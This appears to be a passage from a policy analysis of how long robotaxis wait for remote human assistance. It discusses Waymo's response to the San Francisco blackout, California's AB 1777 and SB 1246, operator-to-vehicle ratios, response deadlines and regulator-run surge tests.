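The best-documented redesign followed the San Francisco power cut, when requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants. Waymo said in its January 2026 filing that a sudden rise in such requests now triggers an alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces how many requests they send. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo said the update would let its cars cross junctions with dark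 signals "more decisively".

The alert addresses the roughly 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. It doesn't help cars already in the queue, but it could keep others from joining. Marking a region goes further, because it lets staff answer a shared question once. During the blackout, assistants had to consider the same power cut separately for each car that sent a request. But a mark in the wrong place, or one left on the map after the power returns, could mislead every car in the region.

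Sending fewer requests also means that the cars make more decisions alone, so some of the risk moves from the wait to the crossing. Waymo counted about 7,000 successful crossings that day, which is encouraging, but some of those cars got confirmation from a human first. Even if all 7,000 had crossed unaided, the true rate of bad crossings could still be as high as about one in 2,300, at 95 per cent confidence.

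Suppose a human check prevents one dangerous crossing in 10,000. Dropping the check for 7,000 crossings would add 0.7 dangerous crossings on an evening like that one, and would prevent much of the obstruction. That may well be a good trade, since most dangerous crossings don't end in a collision and blocking an ambulance can also kill someone. We would need Waymo's record of how often assistants told a car not to go to judge this.

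Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing in March, its incident-response manager could not say how many people the company had added, KQED reports. Its product director told the city's supervisors that Waymo forecasts demand and can increase remote assistance to meet it. Response times grew in December, so this system either did not exist then or did not work fast enough.

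### What the rules require

Rules about waiting can limit how long the person has to answer, prescribe what the machine does in the meantime, or limit how many machines one person supervises.

| Rule | Status | What it limits | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1777 | In force since 1 July 2026 | Time to answer | Emergency officials reach remote staff within 30 seconds |
| California, SB 1246 | Signed 30 September 2026, operative 1 July 2028 | Capacity and dispatch | Enough communications capacity for all remote sessions, and immediate dispatch of technicians |
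| Germany, Road Traffic Act | In force since July 2021 | Behaviour | The car stops in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on |
| United Nations rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | Behaviour | The system brings the car to a lower-risk stop when it cannot continue |
| Maritime code for autonomous ships | Voluntary version planned for 2026, mandatory version for 2032 | Responsibility and procedure | A human master is always responsible for the ship |
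| China, guidelines for driverless taxis | Issued on a trial basis, December 2023 | Machines per person | At most three taxis per remote safety operator |
| United States, small drones | In force since 2016 | Machines per person | One drone per pilot, unless the FAA grants a waiver |

AB 1777 requires a telephone line for emergency officials and a voice link in each car, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. It sets no limit on how long that person may take to move the car. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the blackout. If those calls had come at random over five hours and lasted ten minutes each, five people could have answered more than 99 per cent of them within 30 seconds. A company can therefore comply by using a small separate team to answer these calls, while its cars still wait as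 long as before for answers to their own requests.

The law also covers leaving an area early. Officials can send a company an emergency message marking an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). The deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car in heavy traffic may need much longer to get out.

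SB 1246 adds less about remote assistants than its sponsors wanted. According to the summary of the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This requirement appears to apply to the network, not the staff. A company with 70 assistants can hold about 70 sessions at a time, so it could have enough network capacity for those sessions while hundreds of cars wait for a person. None of these California provisions sets a time limit for answering a request from the car itself.

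Germany's law deals more directly with the wait. It requires a human "technical supervisor", who can shut the driving system down and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, but need not watch the car continuously. The car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, including when it loses its radio link. This requirement protects a single car well. But if the network failed across a city, all the city's cars would have to stop at about the same time, each in what the law calls "as safe a place as possible".

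Braga and Fjørtoft expected the maritime code to become mandatory by 2028, with rules on operators' qualifications, communications and the transfer of control between centres. The International Maritime Organization's revised plan is to make it mandatory in January 2032, after some years of experience with a voluntary version. The limit of six ships per operator in the research literature is a research project's suggestion and has no legal force.

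### The case for and against a ratio

SB 1246 began with a ratio as strict as China's. In April, Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed a version that required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. By May the bill required one for every five. In June the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio, and the enacted law has none.

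Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that when a car has no driver, the nearest human is a remote operator. "We want those remote operators to be at the right ratio," he said in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A ratio is also easy to check, because an inspector needs only a count of the cars on the road and the people on duty, with no estimates for the company to dispute.

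A ratio also limits the wait even when every car requests help at once, an advantage the debate mostly overlooked. With *n* cars per operator and an average of *h* minutes per answer, the last car waits about (*n* − 1) × *h* minutes before an operator turns to it. At one minute per answer, that is 4 minutes with five cars per operator and 42 minutes with 43, Waymo's approximate ratio if its whole fleet is on the road. The formula holds whatever caused the surge, provided each car requests help only once.

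But the four-minute limit applies wherever a car stops, so it is too long on a railway crossing and much shorter than necessary in a parking bay. Staffing costs would also be high. If Waymo had to keep one assistant for every five of its 3,000 cars, it would need 600 on duty instead of 70. If the 70 are now busy 70 per cent of the time, the same work would keep the 600 busy about 8 per cent of the time.

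The evidence for five cars per person, on which both committees relied, comes from a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people monitored simulated vehicles. Participants made their best decisions with five vehicles and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. With only three, the bill's original ratio, they were underloaded, and they tended to micromanage and mistook normal driving for a fault. But Waymo told the Senate Committee on Transportation that its assistants do not watch cars passively and respond only when a car requests help. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many cars one such assistant can serve. The Senate committee found no academic consensus, with studies recommending anything from 2 to 12 vehicles per person.

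Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the ratio was not tied to performance measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. The objection is partly right, because a car that asks for help once a week needs less of an operator's time than one that asks every hour. But request rates don't measure how long each car can safely wait, so a rule that used them alone would have the same main fault as fan-out.

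### A deadline instead

A rule could instead require that nearly all answers arrive before the response deadline. The company would decide whether to meet that requirement with more staff, fewer requests or better places to wait. Early versions of SB 1246 came close to this by requiring a car that was blocking a lane or another listed place to move within 5 minutes of the obstruction's detection if it could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed a technician or a tow truck.

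The Assembly Committee on Transportation called it unrealistic to fine a company because a technician had not reached a stalled car within five minutes in city traffic. That objection is fair for a broken-down car, but the bill allowed 30 minutes for those. The 5-minute limit applied to cars that could still drive, such as most of those waiting at San Francisco's dark junctions, and a remote assistant could have released them without travelling to them. The committee recommended striking this provision too. The enacted law sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only for obstructions that block emergency operations for more than 30 minutes.

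The harder problem is getting the evidence to check a deadline. A regulator needs the time of each request and answer, the car's location, and some reason to think the deadline is sound. Companies still withhold their request rates, and Waymo also withholds its quarterly stoppage data. The bill that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March would include reporting requirements.

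California's new reporting rules will provide only some of the missing data. Earlier drafts of SB 1246 would have required companies to record staffing and response times for remote assistants. According to CalMatters, the enacted version requires companies to report response times only for the technicians who go to the scene, and how they responded to immobilised cars and other incidents. The state's motor vehicle department will publish summaries.

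Companies could also set deadlines they can easily meet, for example by declaring a ten-minute wait in a traffic lane harmless. The regulator could prevent this by setting the limits itself according to where the car is waiting, much as aviation authorities match the permitted communication delay to the spacing between aircraft. It might allow an hour in a parking bay, two minutes in a lane and no planned stop on a railway crossing. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, like any speed limit, but they would be stricter where waiting is more dangerous.

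A record of response times would fit in the safety case, the structured argument that an applicant's vehicles are safe, which the California DMV already requires permit applicants to describe. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department asks how the evidence supports this argument but does not require all the evidence, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. Neither concern would apply to a record of response times.

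### Proof under a surge

Longer deadlines may also tempt a company to cut staff until it has no spare capacity for an emergency. In the earlier calculation, one operator could serve 3 robots that could each wait two minutes, or 23 that could each wait ten. If every robot asks for help at once and each answer takes a minute, the last of the 3 robots waits two minutes, just within its limit, while the last of the 23 waits 22 minutes, more than twice its limit. Both fleets met the same standard on ordinary days, but the one with the better fallback behaviour does worse in the surge because the company used the longer deadline to employ fewer operators.

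A regulator can test for the surge directly. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Cardozo School of Law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Smart Cities Dive quotes their argument that officials shouldn't wait for a real emergency to learn whether a company can meet its obligations.

Such a test could start from the record of 20 December. The company would run its current software through the same dark junctions with 829 cars, and the regulator would count how many got an answer, or moved out of the way, within the time limit for where they stopped. To test the people too, the regulator could send simulated requests to the operators on duty without warning. That would delay real requests, so the regulator would have to run the drill at a quiet hour or bring in extra staff, either of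 which would make the drill less realistic.

Companies would prepare for whatever surge the test contained. A power cut is easy to think of, and Philip Koopman called San Francisco's robotaxi failure "entirely foreseeable". A halt like the one in Wuhan is harder to cover, because a test that measured only response times would pass a company whose operators replied within seconds to cars that could not move. The regulator would need a second scenario in which remote help doesn't work, and would have to measure how long technicians take to clear the road.

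Rules adopted in April 2026 let California's motor vehicle department restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area of operation. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit. The department could therefore require a company that failed the test to run fewer cars until it passed. The company's staffing ratio would then depend on how its cars and operators had performed together, so the legislature would not have to choose a number.
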